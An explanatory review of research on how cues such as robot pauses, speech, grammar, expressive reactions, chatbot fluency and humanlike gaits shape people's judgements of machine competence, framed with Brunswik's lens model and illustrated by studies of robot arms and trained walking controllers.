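# How natural or strange behaviour affects human judgements of AI competence

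## How to tell whether a judge has misread a machine's competence

People estimate what an artificial system can do from more than its results. They also consider how a robot moves, how a program plays a game or how smoothly a chatbot writes. These estimates are often good enough, but psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers study the cases where people overestimate or underestimate a system's ability.

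People can overestimate a robot's competence because of how it reacts to its own results. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, showed people animated clips of a robot attempting jobs such as delivering a drink. Viewers rated the robot as smarter when it reacted to the result than when it showed nothing, even if it only slouched off in disappointment after a failure, which did not help complete the job. An example of underestimation came in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sae Dol. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

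To call either case a misreading, one has to know what the system could do and how reliable the judge's evidence of that ability was.

### Competence and performance

A system's competence is what it can do under suitable conditions, while its performance is what it did on a given task or test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and illustrates it with ordinary speech. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has run out of working memory but still knows the grammar. But an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin does not know the language.

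Firestone, a psychologist, wanted to apply the distinction to machines, mainly image classifiers, but developmental psychologists had needed it long before. Babies drop their favourite toys, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported than at one in which it rests on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and merely have poor control of their hands. The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone uses the term "species-fair" for comparisons like these, in which the experimenter removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability and then tests for it again.

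Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that performance can differ from competence in both directions. A student who cheats passes without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics fails despite having it. The paper's main concern is anthropocentric bias, the habit of denying a system an ability because it fails, or succeeds, in a way unlike a human. Millière and Rathkopf define competence, without reference to what a machine "knows", as a computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. Under generous enough conditions, almost any system would count as competent at almost anything, so a claim about competence is only as clear as its account of the time, tools and instructions the system gets.

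Evaluators don't observe competence directly. They have to infer it from outcome measures, which are scores that depend only on whether the system did the task, and they can do it badly. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that solves mazes. Its success rate is an outcome measure that describes its performance on a particular set of mazes, and a rate of 80 percent could mean very little if those mazes were trivial. The largest maze the program can reliably solve is a fact about the program, and it should stay the same if the set is made easier or harder.

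Three separate terms describe how behaviour looks. Naturalness is how closely behaviour matches what an observer expects of a person or animal. Fluency is how smooth and easy to follow speech or text is, whether or not it is true. Style covers the features of an answer that can change while its content stays the same, such as length, layout and tone.

### Cues and the weight a judge gives them

Judges cannot see competence directly, so they have to infer it from what they can see. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a general description of such inferences, called the lens model. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) introduces the model with a tourist in Manhattan guessing the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist cannot measure a tower but can count its floors or compare it with its neighbours. The number of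 floors and the height relative to neighbouring buildings are cues, which are visible features that a judge uses to estimate a hidden quantity.

Every cue has a validity, which is how well it really predicts the hidden quantity, and a weight, which is how much the judge relies on it. In the usual mathematical version both sides are weighted sums of the same cues:

truth = v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ + … + error

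judgement = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + error

Here the X's are the cues, the v's their validities and the w's the judge's weights. Misreading is the gap between w and v. Using a cue is therefore not in itself a bias. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2025) states that the best anyone can do is weight each cue exactly as strongly as it predicts competence. If fluent systems do know a little more than halting ones, a judge who ignores fluency also makes a mistake.

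Suppose that one extra point of fluency goes with 0.5 points more knowledge among people, but only 0.1 among chatbots. A judge used to listening to people applies the 0.5 to chatbots too. If a chatbot is 4 points above the chatbot average in fluency, the judge puts its knowledge 2 points above average (4 × 0.5). The best estimate is 0.4 points above (4 × 0.1), so the judge overrates it by 1.6 points. If a chatbot is 4 points below average in fluency, the judge puts its knowledge 2 points below average when the best estimate is 0.4 below, and so underrates it by 1.6 points.

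A judge who overrates polished machines and underrates clumsy ones need not have two separate prejudices, because giving too much weight to polish is enough to cause both errors.

The example assumes that the judge has the chatbots' average right. A judge who also thought all chatbots were one point less knowledgeable than they are would overrate the smooth one by only 0.6 and underrate the halting one by 2.6. This bias shifts every judgement by the same amount, so it cannot explain why the judge rates the two so far apart. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models as judges, similarly points out that a general lean toward answering "human" affects all texts alike when the task is to decide whether an AI wrote them.

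A judge can weight the cues correctly and still be inaccurate. Provided the error terms in the two sums are unrelated, Scholten and colleagues' version of the model gives the correlation between judgement and truth as a product of three quantities: how predictable the truth is from the cues, how consistently the judge applies a rule, and how well that rule matches the best one. If the cues allow a correlation of at most 0.4, even a flawless judge gets only 0.4. The correlation can also fail to reveal wrong weights. In the invented example, where fluency is the only cue, the judge ranks the chatbots in the same order as an ideal judge and gets the same correlation with the truth, but exaggerates the differences between them fivefold. When there is another cue to weigh, such as whether the chatbot's facts check out, giving fluency too much weight distorts the order as well.

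People seem to correct the weight they give a cue when they get good feedback. Forsgren and colleagues had 909 participants choose repeatedly among three shapes with different areas and prices, and after each choice showed them which shape would have paid best. A feature such as being pre-selected pointed to the best shape more often for some participants than for others, though participants were not told this. People followed the feature roughly in proportion to how well it predicted the best choice.

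In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found something similar in a real labour market, an online platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became more closely tailored to the job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52 percent. The fall was immediate and was larger among experienced employers. Part of it could be because letters had grown more alike, but employers also turned to applicants' work histories, which looks like a deliberate decision to give letters less weight and work histories more.

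Chatbot users seldom get such clear feedback, since they may never learn whether an answer was right. Scholten and colleagues cite evidence that people who do not yet know an environment start by giving weight to what stands out rather than to what predicts outcomes. Nearly everyone is in that position with a new kind of machine. The rules people use to judge each other may not help much. *The black sheep effect*, a study of attitudes to robots, repeats one such rule from research on people, that positive evidence of competence counts for a lot because competence is hard to fake. That rule is risky to apply to text when a tool can tailor a cover letter for anyone who asks.

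### What an experiment has to do

An experimenter can test for misreading by holding ability fixed and varying appearance. Takayama and colleagues did this with animated clips, keeping the robot, the task and the result the same while adding or leaving out expressive movement. If ratings of ability differ between the two sets of clips, the movement must have caused the difference.

Even then, the viewers' judgement may be reasonable. Outside the laboratory, a robot that droops after failing has presumably detected the failure, an ability that an oblivious robot lacks. Viewers who give credit for the droop could be following a rule that usually works, but in an experiment where drooping no longer indicates that ability. Finding out whether the rule usually works requires measuring how reliably the cue indicates the ability among machines in ordinary use.

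The other approach is to compare judgements with an outcome measure across many cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a study by Einhorn in which physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides. Einhorn compared their judgements with how many months the patients then lived. A similar study of robots would compare viewers' estimates of competence with the robots' success rates. The tasks would need to be of the right difficulty because, as Burden notes, two systems that both score 99 percent may still differ in ability if the test cannot separate strong performers. The robots' grace and skill would also need to vary independently. Otherwise the study might show that viewers err but not which cue misled them.

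Asking the judges what swayed them is a poor substitute for either method. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which concerns how people rate AI responses, reviews earlier work in which researchers used many repeated judgements to estimate how much weight each judge gave to different factors, then asked the judges to report those weights themselves. The judges had only partial insight into their own weighting.

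### Liking, humanlikeness and competence

The experimenter also needs to ask judges about the machine's ability. Many studies record whether people like a system, trust it or find it humanlike, and readers can easily mistake these results for judgements of ability.

Takayama and colleagues collected several of these ratings together, on scales from 1 to 7. Viewers who saw a robot show forethought before acting, for instance by looking over a door handle and scratching its head, rated it more appealing (4.83 against 4.27) and more approachable (5.05 against 4.54) than viewers who saw the robot without forethought. Forethought made no significant difference to ratings of competence or intelligence. The robot's reactions after the task raised the combined rating of competence and intelligence but made no significant difference to appeal. These results suggest that liking a robot and thinking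 it able are separate attitudes, although a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish "human-level" systems, which match or exceed people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which share people's patterns of error and uncertainty. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like. Perceived humanlikeness and perceived competence are loosely related, at least for robots' looks. In *Calm beats cute*, a study of four designs for a breathing companion robot, perceived humanlikeness accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in competence ratings. Participants judged two of the designs equally humanlike but rated the meditative-looking one more competent than the cartoonish one (3.75 against 3.45).

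Trust combines an estimate of ability with a guess about intentions, so people might rate a program that picks any lock in seconds as fully competent and still not trust it at all. Some people also trust more readily than others. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) applies Brunswik's model to trust and notes that the same system can leave different people with different impressions.

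### Ratings and votes

Researchers mostly collect judgements as ratings or votes. On a rating scale, a judge scores each system separately. Takayama and colleagues' competence scale ran from "incompetent" to "very competent", and Ying and colleagues, rechecking the answer keys of several AI tests, had participants drag sliders from 0 to 100. Ratings show how far apart a judge places the systems as well as their order, but one judge may give a 5 where another with the same opinion gives a 6.

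A pairwise vote gets round this problem. The judge sees two outputs or two systems and picks the better one, without having to say by how much. The Bradley–Terry model is a formula that turns many such votes into one strength score for each competitor. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a−b))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Competitors with equal scores each win half the time, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger competitor 73 percent of the votes. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

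The formula works for wins of any kind, so its scores measure competence only as well as those wins do. Scores from chess games are based on actual outcomes, while scores from human votes reflect whatever the voters preferred. If most voters overvalue fluency, fluent systems will score too high. Collecting more votes of the same kind makes the scores more precise but doesn't correct that error.

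## How a robot's movement and speech change what people think it can do

Most experiments on robots collect ratings rather than votes, and the most tightly controlled ones change very little between clips. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) used a robot arm that carried a cup from a table to where a person would take it. The arm always followed the same path and completed the movement. Only the timing varied, so if people rated the arm's ability differently, they were responding to the timing.

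### Pauses and changes of speed

Zhou and colleagues began with open questions to avoid suggesting answers. They made 20 versions of the robot's movement by combining two overall speeds, five patterns of speeding up and slowing down, and a pause or no pause. Sixty-one people recruited online each judged eight versions and described the robot in their own words. Many described it as smooth and natural, or jerky and mechanical. Even more of the descriptions used words like "deliberate" or "hesitant". Both words can describe a slow robot, but only "hesitant" suggests it may not be able to do the task, so the researchers asked about confidence and competence separately in later experiments.

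Forty people then rated four versions, fast or slow and with or without a pause, on 7-point scales. Pausing lowered ratings of competence (F = 65.81) and naturalness (F = 68.01). The F statistic compares the differences between versions with the remaining variation in ratings, and chance alone gives values around 1. It measures how clear an effect is, not how many points the ratings changed. Speed had no significant effect on competence. A faster arm seemed more confident (F = 10.79), but the pause changed confidence ratings more.

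The versions with and without a pause lasted equally long, so viewers weren't marking the arm down for taking longer. If they had been judging efficiency, their judgements should have depended on speed, not on the pause. Some said the pausing robot seemed to be "planning", as though it were unsure of something or trying to locate an object.

Another 40 people rated versions with different changes of speed. The more often the arm changed speed, the less competent it seemed (F = 21.30), but viewers liked it to start fast and then slow down. They rated this pattern significantly more competent than speeding up and then slowing down again, and several said the robot was slowing to hand the object over smoothly. Changing speed apparently does little harm when viewers can see a reason for it.

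People do not always view a robot favourably when it slows down. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), a study of robots in manufacturing, participants rated a robot that slowed while avoiding a person as more hesitant, weaker and rougher than one that sped up. The difference in hesitancy was only about 0.3 points, and these ratings do not measure skill. Slowing near a person may well be the safer choice, even if it makes the robot look worse.

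Zhou and colleagues found that pauses lowered ratings of both a robot's naturalness and its competence. They did not vary naturalness on its own, so the pauses may have lowered each rating separately, and the results don't show that unnatural movement makes a robot look incompetent. We also can't infer how skilled people think a robot is from how they feel about natural movement. In *Effects of Form and Motion on Judgments of Social Robots' Animacy, Likability* (Castro-Gonzalez, Admoni and Scassellati, 2016), people played noughts and crosses against a robot. Smooth, lifelike motion made the robot more likeable whatever its body looked like, but it also made a humanlike robot more disturbing.

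The link between pausing and apparent confidence has held up better. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) showed 55 people pairs of animated clips in which an arm reached towards an object. Forty-six picked the arm with the shorter pause as the more confident, and two picked the one with the longer pause. The researchers asked only about confidence. For competence, they cite *Employing Laban Shape for Generating Emotionally and Functionally Expressive Trajectories* (Bangalore Raghu, Lohrmann and colleagues, 2025), in which observers associated hesitant arm movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success.

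How viewers interpret a pause also depends on the arm's other movements. One of Bector's clips combined two pauses with sideways turns, as if the arm were looking the object over. Of the 55 viewers, 29 called that arm curious and 13 called it hesitant. Longer pauses made a retreating arm look more hesitant, but made no clear difference to how curious the turning arm seemed (24 viewers chose one version and 22 the other).

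Ten people who watched a robot arm in person rated it as more intelligent when it paused for 2 seconds before lifting a game piece than when it paused for 0.2 seconds (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025, *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*). The arm moved the piece one square forward in Geister, a board game in which players try to protect some of their pieces and trick the opponent into capturing others. When the same people watched recordings, the difference was no longer significant.

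This result gives little reason to doubt the cup experiment. Tashiro and colleagues compared six changes of timing on seven scales, which makes 42 tests of the live arm. About two of those would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, and two did. They report no correction for the number of tests, and they had only ten participants, so a larger experiment on pauses before a decision is needed. If the difference is real, it may be because a player who stops before a move could be thinking about strategy, while someone who stops halfway across a room with a cup has less to think about.

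### What talking adds

Speech is less related to lifting and carrying than timing is, so it is a stricter test of whether people credit a robot with abilities it has not shown. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, filmed a robot fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes nearby. In half the videos the robot left the kitchen with the meal, and in the rest it dropped the meal on the floor and did not acknowledge the accident. Depending on the video, the robot also worked in silence, warned the actor that it was about to move backwards, made small talk about a basketball game, or combined the warning with the small talk.

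After exclusions, the study had 186 participants, who each watched two of the eight videos. Cha and colleagues listed 14 household jobs, including laundry, lawn work and child care, and asked how far participants agreed that the robot could do each, rather than asking whether it was "competent". This comes closer to measuring judgements of competence than most robot studies do, because participants had to predict how the robot would manage jobs they had not seen it attempt.

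Robots that spoke scored 4.74 out of 7 for physical ability and silent ones scored 4.35. Success mattered about three times as much. Robots that fetched the meal averaged 5.30, while those that dropped it averaged 4.04. Speech raised ratings of social ability far more, from 2.02 to 4.92, which seems reasonable because a silent robot gives no evidence that it can hold a conversation.

The extra 0.39 points for physical ability are harder to justify, because the researchers had scripted the dialogue and it added nothing to what the robot could lift or clean. They use the term over-perception when a real improvement, in this case speech, leads people to see further improvements that do not exist. They use under-perception when people fail to credit a real improvement. Both terms describe how opinion responds to a change in the robot, whereas overestimation and underestimation describe how far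 opinion is from the truth. For example, someone who already thinks a domestic robot can do everything may give no credit to a better model. That person under-perceives the improvement and may overestimate both robots.

The kind of speech may matter too. Among robots that fetched the meal, those that made small talk scored 5.59 and those that gave warnings 5.18. Among robots that dropped it, the order reversed, with 3.93 for small talk and 4.14 for warnings. Participants' comments suggest that the robot's chat about basketball led them to expect a capable machine, which made the dropped meal and the robot's failure to notice it seem odd. One said the warnings "revealed its limitations".

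The reversal appears only in the averages, however attractive the explanation for it. A test of whether the effect of each kind of speech depended on success was not significant, so the small gap on failure could be noise. The comparison is also between small talk and warnings, so it does not show whether a robot that is likely to drop things would do better to keep quiet.

Cha and colleagues' evidence for under-perception comes from a much smaller study. They showed people two videos of the robot fetching the meal, one lasting 2.3 minutes and the other half as long. In the shorter video, the robot moved much faster than robots of the time could. Viewers noticed the difference but said that the faster robot was still too slow, or that speed did not affect whether it could do other jobs. The faster robot's average rating for physical ability was 4.00, which was not significantly different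 from the slower robot's 3.66.

However, the study kept only 14 of its 20 participants, and the rise of 0.34 points is nearly as large as the 0.39 points for talking. The researchers could tell an effect of that size from chance with 186 people but not with 14, so the two studies don't show that speech impresses people more than speed. The cup experiment better supports the idea that speed matters little, since 40 people each rated both fast and slow versions.

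### How much a reaction is worth

A robot can also react to its own success or failure without speaking. Takayama and colleagues showed 273 people professionally animated clips of a robot. In some, the robot raised its torso slightly and rolled away at a lively pace after succeeding, or sank and slumped off after failing. Its average score for "smartness", which combined competence and intelligence, was 3.86 without a reaction and 4.72 with one. The average was 3.86 when the robot failed and 4.74 when it succeeded.

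On these figures, a change of posture raised the ratings as much as succeeding at the task. However, the reaction combined posture, pace and small movements towards or away from the person, so nobody can say which of them affected the ratings. The robot was also animated, and did not obey all the physical limits of the real one. And viewers seem to have been partly rating the performance they had just seen, rather than the robot's overall competence. Each viewer saw the same robot succeed twice and fail twice, and the ratings fell by almost 0.9 points after the failures. A viewer with a settled opinion of what the robot could do would probably have changed their rating less from clip to clip.

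Readable behaviour may also make people surer without making them more accurate. In the experiment, viewers were more certain that they knew what the robot was trying to do when it showed forethought before acting (5.69 against 5.20 out of 7), but their written descriptions were not significantly more likely to name the right action. The researchers scored those descriptions by looking for one of two key verbs per scene, such as "serve" or "deliver" for the robot with a drink. This crude measure could have missed a real improvement.

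### When the mistakes are in plain view

In the robot-arm experiment with the cup, the arm never failed, so viewers had little besides timing to judge it by. A fairer test of whether manner or results matter more to people would vary both and make the results easy to check.

*What Am I?* (Ali, Green and Iqbal, 2024) tested how a robot's mistakes and grammar affect people's ratings of it. Sixty people played a guessing game in person with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot described an animal, the player named it from a list of animals and their characteristics, and the robot said whether the guess was right. For half the players, it always judged correctly. For the others, it rejected correct guesses and gave the wrong animal as the answer. Half of each group heard good English and half heard grammatical errors ("What I am?"). Correct grammar is a narrower kind of fluency than smooth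 speech in general. After three rounds, the players rated the robot on 5-point scales.

A robot that used good grammar and gave correct answers scored 4.07 for intelligence, and one that did neither scored 1.93. A robot with good grammar but wrong answers scored 3.27, and one with bad grammar but correct answers scored 3.40. Good grammar raised the score almost as much as correct answers did, even though players had the correct answers in front of them.

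Intelligence is a broad term, and people can reasonably count grammar towards it. Reliability ratings should depend more on correct answers, and they seem to have done so. The well-spoken robot that got the animals wrong scored 3.20 for reliability, while the ungrammatical one that got them right scored 3.73. The groups were too small to tell these two cases apart with any certainty. On both the intelligence and reliability scales, the only significant differences were between the robot with both faults and each of the others.

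Ali and colleagues also conclude that correct play matters more than grammar when people judge whether the robot is a good teammate. They base this on the finding that the ungrammatical but correct robot scored significantly higher than the robot with both faults, while the grammatical but incorrect one did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one difference can be significant and another not even when they are nearly the same size, and the researchers report no test comparing the two differences directly.

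The table compares the effect of success with the effect of manner in the studies that varied both. Each figure for the guessing game is averaged over the other factor. For example, the 1.0 for grammar is the average gain from speaking grammatically, across right and wrong answers.

| Study | What people rated | Gain from success | Gain from manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | Ability at physical jobs (1–7) | 1.3 | 0.4 (speaking) |
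| Takayama and colleagues | Smartness (1–7) | 0.9 | 0.9 (reacting to the result) |
| Ali and colleagues | Intelligence (1–5) | 1.1 | 1.0 (correct grammar) |
| Ali and colleagues | Reliability (1–5) | 1.3 | 0.8 (correct grammar) |

Whether a robot succeeds clearly matters more than how it moves or speaks when people judge its ability to do particular physical jobs and the failure is dropping a meal on the floor. The two matter about equally when people judge whether the robot seems smart or intelligent. One plausible reason is that people answer a specific question using the evidence relevant to it, but draw on all their impressions to answer a general one. Three experiments with different robots and scales cannot establish this. The effect sizes also depend on what the researchers chose to compare, so worse grammar or a more dramatic accident would have changed them.

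People also judge how a robot moves by the results when its movement affects them directly. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met the robot under five control programs. Under two of them, the robot showed early which side it would pass on and adapted to where the person was walking, and participants rated its competence 5.75 and 5.66 out of 9. They rated it 4.62 under a program that only made its destination obvious. That program sent the robot straight down the hallway, the most predictable path to the far end, but participants complained that it ignored where they were.

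In this case the low rating was at least partly deserved. Goyal and colleagues estimated that the robot did 23 percent of the work of avoiding a collision under the best-rated program and 9 percent under the worst-rated one. Under the best-rated program, a comfortable gap was assured 1.63 seconds before the robot and the person were closest, compared with 0.08 seconds under the worst. How a robot passes someone in a hallway is a large part of how well it does the job, so a person who rates it lower for moving straight at them has not been misled by appearances.

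Ratings may still miss real differences when people are busy. The researchers repeated the experiment with 45 other people, who were listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. The robot's clearer signals still helped them walk more smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect the benefit. That would be under-perception in Cha's sense, caused by distraction rather than a mistaken idea about robots.

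### Why a pause looks like doubt

Zhou and colleagues went on to propose a mathematical account of what goes on in a viewer's head. It starts from the assumption that viewers expect a robot to time its movements sensibly, given what it knows. They then reason backwards from the timing to what the robot must know. In symbols, the viewer expects

P(timing | state) ∝ e^(−λ·cost)

Here the state is something hidden, such as whether the robot is confident, and the cost of each timing depends on that state. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Timings with a low cost are more likely, and λ sets how strictly this holds. If λ is 0, the robot is equally likely to choose any timing. If λ is very large, it almost always chooses the cheapest. The viewer turns the expectation round with Bayes' rule:

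P(state | timing) ∝ P(timing | state) × P(state)

The last term is the prior, meaning how likely the viewer thought each state was before seeing the movement.

For confidence, the model penalises both the time a movement takes and the uncertainty the robot has left at the end. It assumes that the robot gathers information as it goes and sees more clearly when it moves slowly or stands still. A pause therefore reduces uncertainty, and it helps an unsure robot more than a confident one. The model measures uncertainty as 1 divided by precision, with a starting precision of 1 for a confident robot and 0.5 for an unsure one. If a pause adds 0.5 to either robot's precision, the unsure robot's uncertainty falls from 2 to 1, while the confident robot's falls only from 1 to 0.67. Because an unsure robot has more reason to stop, a viewer who sees a robot stop has some reason to think it is unsure.

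An invented case with simpler costs shows how strong the inference can be. Set λ to 1 and let the robot either move smoothly or pause. For a confident robot, smooth motion costs 1 and pausing costs 3. For an unsure one, smooth motion costs 2 and pausing costs 1.5. The chance of a pause is then

confident robot: e^−3 / (e^−1 + e^−3) = 0.12

unsure robot: e^−1.5 / (e^−2 + e^−1.5) = 0.62

If the viewer starts with even odds, one pause lowers the chance that the robot is confident from 50 percent to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.62), or 16 percent. Smooth motion would raise it to 70 percent, a smaller shift, because unsure robots in this example also move smoothly fairly often.

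Zhou and colleagues compared their model's predictions with people's average confidence ratings for eight different timings and found a correlation of 0.86. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had adjusted three of the model's settings to match those same eight averages. But when they fitted the model to random ratings, the average correlation was only 0.3, so the model does seem to capture something about how people reason. They also built models for naturalness and for the weight of the cup, but none for competence.

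Pausing had no significant effect on how heavy people thought the cup was, even though an arm might well pause because its load is heavy. People seem to have attributed the pause to the robot rather than to its task, which fits the model's general idea.

Later researchers have predicted such readings by learning from data instead of writing down a cost function. In *Influencing Behavioral Attributions to Robot Motion During Task Execution*, Walker, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the qualities people attributed to a robot from the path it took. Its predictions remained accurate in a household layout it had not been trained on. People's impressions of robots are evidently regular enough to predict, though they may not be accurate.

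That depends on why the robot paused. Takayama and colleagues note that robots tend to stand still while they compute a movement and then start suddenly. Even robotics researchers have mistaken a computing robot for an idle one and narrowly avoided being hit by its arm. These pauses may have nothing to do with how sure the robot is. If computing delays cause all the pauses, confident and unsure robots pause equally often, and a pause should leave the viewer's estimate at 50 percent. A viewer who says 16 percent has calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the pause reflects the robot's confidence. In lens model terms, the viewer has given heavy weight to a cue with no validity.

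If the robot chooses some pauses and computer delays cause others, the effect on a viewer's estimate should be in between. Suppose that delays interrupt half of all movements at random and that the robot chooses its timing as before in the rest. A confident robot then pauses 56 percent of the time and an unsure one 81 percent, so a pause should lower the estimate only to 41 percent. To work that out, a viewer would need to know how often the computer delays the robot, which they can't tell by watching.

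A single pause sways people less when they already have experience with the robot. A viewer who is already 95 percent sure that the robot is confident, and who misreads the pause in the same way as before, drops only to 78 percent. Most of the experiments described here dealt with first impressions, when people have no such experience and a single pause or remark can strongly affect their judgement.

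A viewer who correctly recognises that a robot is uncertain can still misjudge its competence. In the model, an unsure robot pauses because it sees better while standing still, so a robot that stops to check where the cup is may be more likely to deliver it than one that keeps moving. Bector and colleagues point out that a robot can also look more certain and capable than it is if it moves the same way however much it knows. They would like robots to hesitate when they are uncertain, which would make hesitation a useful cue. So far, they have set the pauses and retreats by hand, and their robot arm's hesitation does not depend on what it perceives.

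## Robots that move strangely but work well

In the experiments on pauses and speech, researchers chose how the robot behaved, but many walking robots now learn their movements through reinforcement learning. A controller (the program that commands the motors) tries actions in a simulator, and training adjusts it to increase its reward. Some of the resulting robots move oddly but are very hard to knock over, so they are a good test of whether natural movement is a valid cue to ability.

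### Why trained robots look odd

Engineers usually reward a walking robot for keeping to a commanded speed and staying upright. In *Predictive Style Matching*, Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) point out that these rewards rarely specify how the arms, torso and hips should move together, so training often produces a stiff, lopsided gait.

Many different gaits can also earn a robot about the same reward. Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021) note in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* that a person can travel at 2 metres per second by jogging, jumping, limping or using one leg. Animals mostly settle on gaits that keep them stable and save energy, so a limping animal probably has something wrong with it, and the naturalness of its gait is a useful cue to how well it can move. Training a robot with rewards only for speed and balance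 does not discourage limping, so the robot's limp may not be a sign that it moves badly.

In *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulated humanoid with no human examples to copy learned an extreme gait, leaping along with one leg always in front. Even Boston Dynamics' default controller for its Atlas robot keeps the arms nearly fixed relative to the torso. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compare that controller with their own in *HuMBLE* and conclude that even highly capable controllers need not show humanlike features.

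### Copying people and staying upright

Nedelchev and colleagues trained three controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They kept the simulator, amount of training and push schedule the same, and varied only the part of the reward that concerned style.

One controller received the task reward alone. Another also earned reward for copying recordings of people walking. At each moment, the software looked up the pose in the recording and compared the robot's upper body with it:

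style reward = exp(−average of (joint error ÷ tolerance)²)

A robot in exactly the recorded pose gets a style reward of 1. If every joint is off by twice its tolerance, the reward is e^−4, or about 0.02. The recording doesn't change when something pushes the robot, so a robot that has to throw out an arm or twist its torso to stay up loses style reward.

The new method, Predictive Style Matching, uses the same formula with a different target. The researchers first trained a separate network on human walking data to predict a person's upper-body movement from the last half-second of leg movement and the commanded speed. The network also predicts gait features such as step length and width. If the robot stumbles, the target changes with its leg movement, so the style reward is less likely to work against the recovery. The robot needs the network only during training.

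Nedelchev and colleagues measured how humanlike the robot's motion was by calculating the distance between its upper-body movements and the recordings, allowing for small differences in timing. The task-only controller scored 2.41 and the new method scored 0.31, where lower means closer to human. The copying controller scored lowest, partly because the researchers compared it with the same recordings it had learned to copy.

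The researchers then pushed the simulated robots. The task-only controller fell 4.1 percent of the time, the new method 4.4 percent and the copying controller 21.5 percent. When the copying controller recovered, it took 1.8 seconds to return to the commanded speed, about twice as long as the other two. It did worst against sideways pushes, which fits their explanation, because recovering from those pushes requires the largest departure from the recorded walk.

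The most humanlike walker fell five times as often as the others, so anyone who picked it as the steadiest would have been wrong. But looking human did not in itself make the robot fall, since the task-only controller and the new method fell about equally often even though one was eight times as far from human motion as the other. Zhang and colleagues also report that their humanlike controller was about as robust as one trained without human data. In these comparisons, the look of a gait was a poor guide to how well the robot would cope with a push.

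### Natural gaits that viewers rated

Nedelchev and colleagues measured likeness with software and did not ask people to rate the gaits. Several of the same researchers had collected such ratings earlier. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot* (2023), Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues showed 51 people videos of a simulated humanoid walking with three gaits, each from a different controller. One controller had learned only by imitation, one without imitation, and one from a balance of imitation and other rewards. The motions to imitate came from an optimisation program, not from recordings of people.

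| | Imitation only | Balanced | No imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, median rating (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Recovered from a straight push | 25% | 29% | 58% |
| Recovered from a twisting push | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Recovered from both at once | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| Energy cost of walking (human: 0.2) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The more natural a gait looked, the less often the robot recovered from being pushed, and this held for every push tested. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the G1 controllers, because the imitation-only controller also received no penalty for falling during training, which alone could have made it prone to falling. The researchers also pushed the robot while it was commanded to stand still, whereas viewers had rated it walking.

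The controller trained without imitation, which produced the odd-looking gait, used about 70 percent more energy than the balanced one. It also kept the body low, which put a heavy load on the knees. In a real robot, that could drain the battery and perhaps wear out the joints sooner. A viewer who called this gait clumsy would have noticed a real fault, even if they wrongly expected the robot to fall easily.

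Yang and colleagues found no clear link between imitating humans and energy use, so an unnatural gait need not be wasteful. But all four kinds of network they trained earned more reward on the robot's main task with human examples than without them. The best improved from 541 to 652, out of a possible 750.

The controllers trained to imitate a recorded walk were worse at handling pushes. They withstood pushes of 280 to 300 newton-seconds, while those trained without imitation withstood 400 to 550. Yang and colleagues think this is because a robot rewarded for staying close to a recorded walk encounters fewer situations during training. Results from one network support the idea that training matters more than how humanlike the gait looks. This network had a walking cycle built into its design and learned a symmetrical, humanlike gait without any examples. It withstood 400 newton-seconds, the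 least of the four networks trained without imitation but more than any trained with it.

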